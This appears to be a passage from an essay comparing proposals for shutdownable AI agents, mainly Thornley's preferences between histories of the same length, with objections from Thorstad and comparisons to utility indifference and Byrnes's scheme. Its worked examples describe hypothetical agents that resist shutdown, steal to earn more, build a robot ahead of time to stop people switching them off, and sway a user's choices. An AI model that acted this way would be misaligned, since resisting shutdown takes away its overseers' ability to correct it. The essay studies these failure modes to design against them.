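2. A competent agent doesn't pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them. Suppose a shop gives you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. If you don't prefer any flavour to any other, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
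3. Resisting shutdown shifts probability from short histories to long ones. By the first two steps, the agent won't pay to do this. Thornley calls this property neutrality.
4. Resisting nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals, so it nearly always has a cost. A neutral agent therefore allows shutdown in nearly all situations.

His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips.

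| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resists shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of history. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip at both lengths, so the neutral agent allows it, even though nobody gave it good goals.

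Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which one option is better for a short history and the other for a long one. With some further conditions, including transitivity and a weak form of independence, Thornley derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up the expected utilities for each length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn $1 today and nothing tomorrow, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow. Adding what it earns if switched off after today to what it earns if switched off after tomorrow gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the first option and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so it chooses the second. It behaves like a utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be switched off. Thornley considers this an improvement on Armstrong's agents, which act as if nobody will ever switch them off and so make long-term investments even when shutdown is almost certain.

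### What neutrality costs

A neutral agent can be reckless. In one of Thornley's cases, it can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it will earn another $100 the next day if it is still running. Stealing makes shutdown 99 per cent likely, while working makes it 1 per cent likely. Working therefore earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3. But the agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley answers that people can switch it off and retrain it to dislike stealing.

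Thorstad thinks the loss is more serious. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents to choose at random between histories of different lengths. Thorstad describes a small grid in which such an agent can press a button to run for five steps instead of two and reach more coins. The agent presses the button only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

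Thornley responds to this kind of comparison by saying that the tax dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and being jailed, whereas a neutral agent has no such preference between a long history and a short one. So the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But its owner prefers $100 to $3, so Thorstad is right that she bears a cost. Whether that cost is worth bearing depends on how likely her agent would otherwise be to resist her.

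The agent also resists in some situations. Suppose surviving an attempt to switch it off would show the paperclip agent that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step. Resisting then totals 0 + 10 = 10, and allowing shutdown totals 1 + 3 = 4. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting, and would rarely succeed.

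### Money pumps and bad news

Agents with gaps in their preferences can be exploited by the money pump with the cinema and museum tickets. A POST agent might complete its preferences to protect itself, and then resist shutdown. Thornley answers that the agent can instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers, including Gustafsson, argue that it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on past events. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and that it clearly can.

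The gaps may also rarely matter once the agent is in use. A competent agent never rules out any length, so its real options all give some chance to the same lengths. Thornley's stronger rule ranks all such options as long as the number of lengths is finite.

The more serious problem is that neutral agents violate independence. Suppose an agent will earn $1 on each of the first two days. A coin flip then determines whether the third day is worth nothing or $3. If it is worth $3, people will probably switch the agent off before it can earn the money. The agent could build a robot now that would stop people from switching it off in that case.

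| | Chance of two days, earning $2 | Chance of three days, earning $2 | Chance of three days, earning $5 | Average if it runs for three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't build the robot | 40% | 50% | 10% | $2.50 |
| Builds the robot | 10% | 50% | 40% | $3.33 |

The average for two days is $2 in both rows, so the agent builds the robot if the robot is free. But if it waits until after the toss, it won't pay anything to resist, because resisting would then cost money at every length. The agent therefore builds a robot to do something it would later refuse to do itself, which makes it dynamically inconsistent. It resembles the assistant that paid for a lock on Alice's app because it didn't trust its later self.

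Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice, because such commitments use up resources. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it, though with these figures it would pay up to about $0.42. Thornley adds that the agent would choose the cheapest way to commit itself, which would probably be easy to notice, so people could switch the agent off first.

### How the three proposals compare

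| Proposal | Is the agent dynamically consistent? | What the proposal rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Yes, in the three-step model | Paying just to make a press more or less likely | Machines that ignore the button; an arm that presses it after bad news |
| Byrnes's combined score | Yes, if it is a fixed function of the history | Taking control away from people for a small gain | Taking control for a large enough gain |
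| Thornley's same-length preferences | Not if it can commit itself cheaply before news arrives | Paying just to run for longer or shorter | Stealing; resisting shutdown for its own sake |

The first two entries on consistency come with conditions. In a longer episode, utility indifference needs a separate correction for every partial history, and recomputing the corrections along the way could bring back the moving-baseline problem from Bob's case. Byrnes's AI learns its idea of human control from experience, so if that idea changes, the function it maximises changes too, and it may abandon its earlier plans.

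The vacuity objection affects Byrnes's proposal most directly, because almost any plan could score well under some idea of control. But Thornley's guarantee has a similar gap. Suppose an agent gets 5 points for every step on which it blocks its off switch. Blocking the switch can then be the better choice for every length, so the agent does it without breaking any of Thornley's conditions. Thornley accepts that his proposal must exclude agents that value resistance for its own sake. This restricts what the agent can care about far less than Byrnes's proposal does, since an agent that cares only about paperclips already passes.

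Thornley's proposal also covers only one kind of changed instruction. A history in which Alice asks for a salad can be exactly as long as one in which she asks for a burger, so a neutral assistant may still give something up to influence her choice of dinner. The assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe compares histories only when the same instructions apply, so it would not rank the salad history against the burger history. If it also refused to give anything up to make one of them more likely than the other, it would have no reason to spend Monday night working on Alice's fears.
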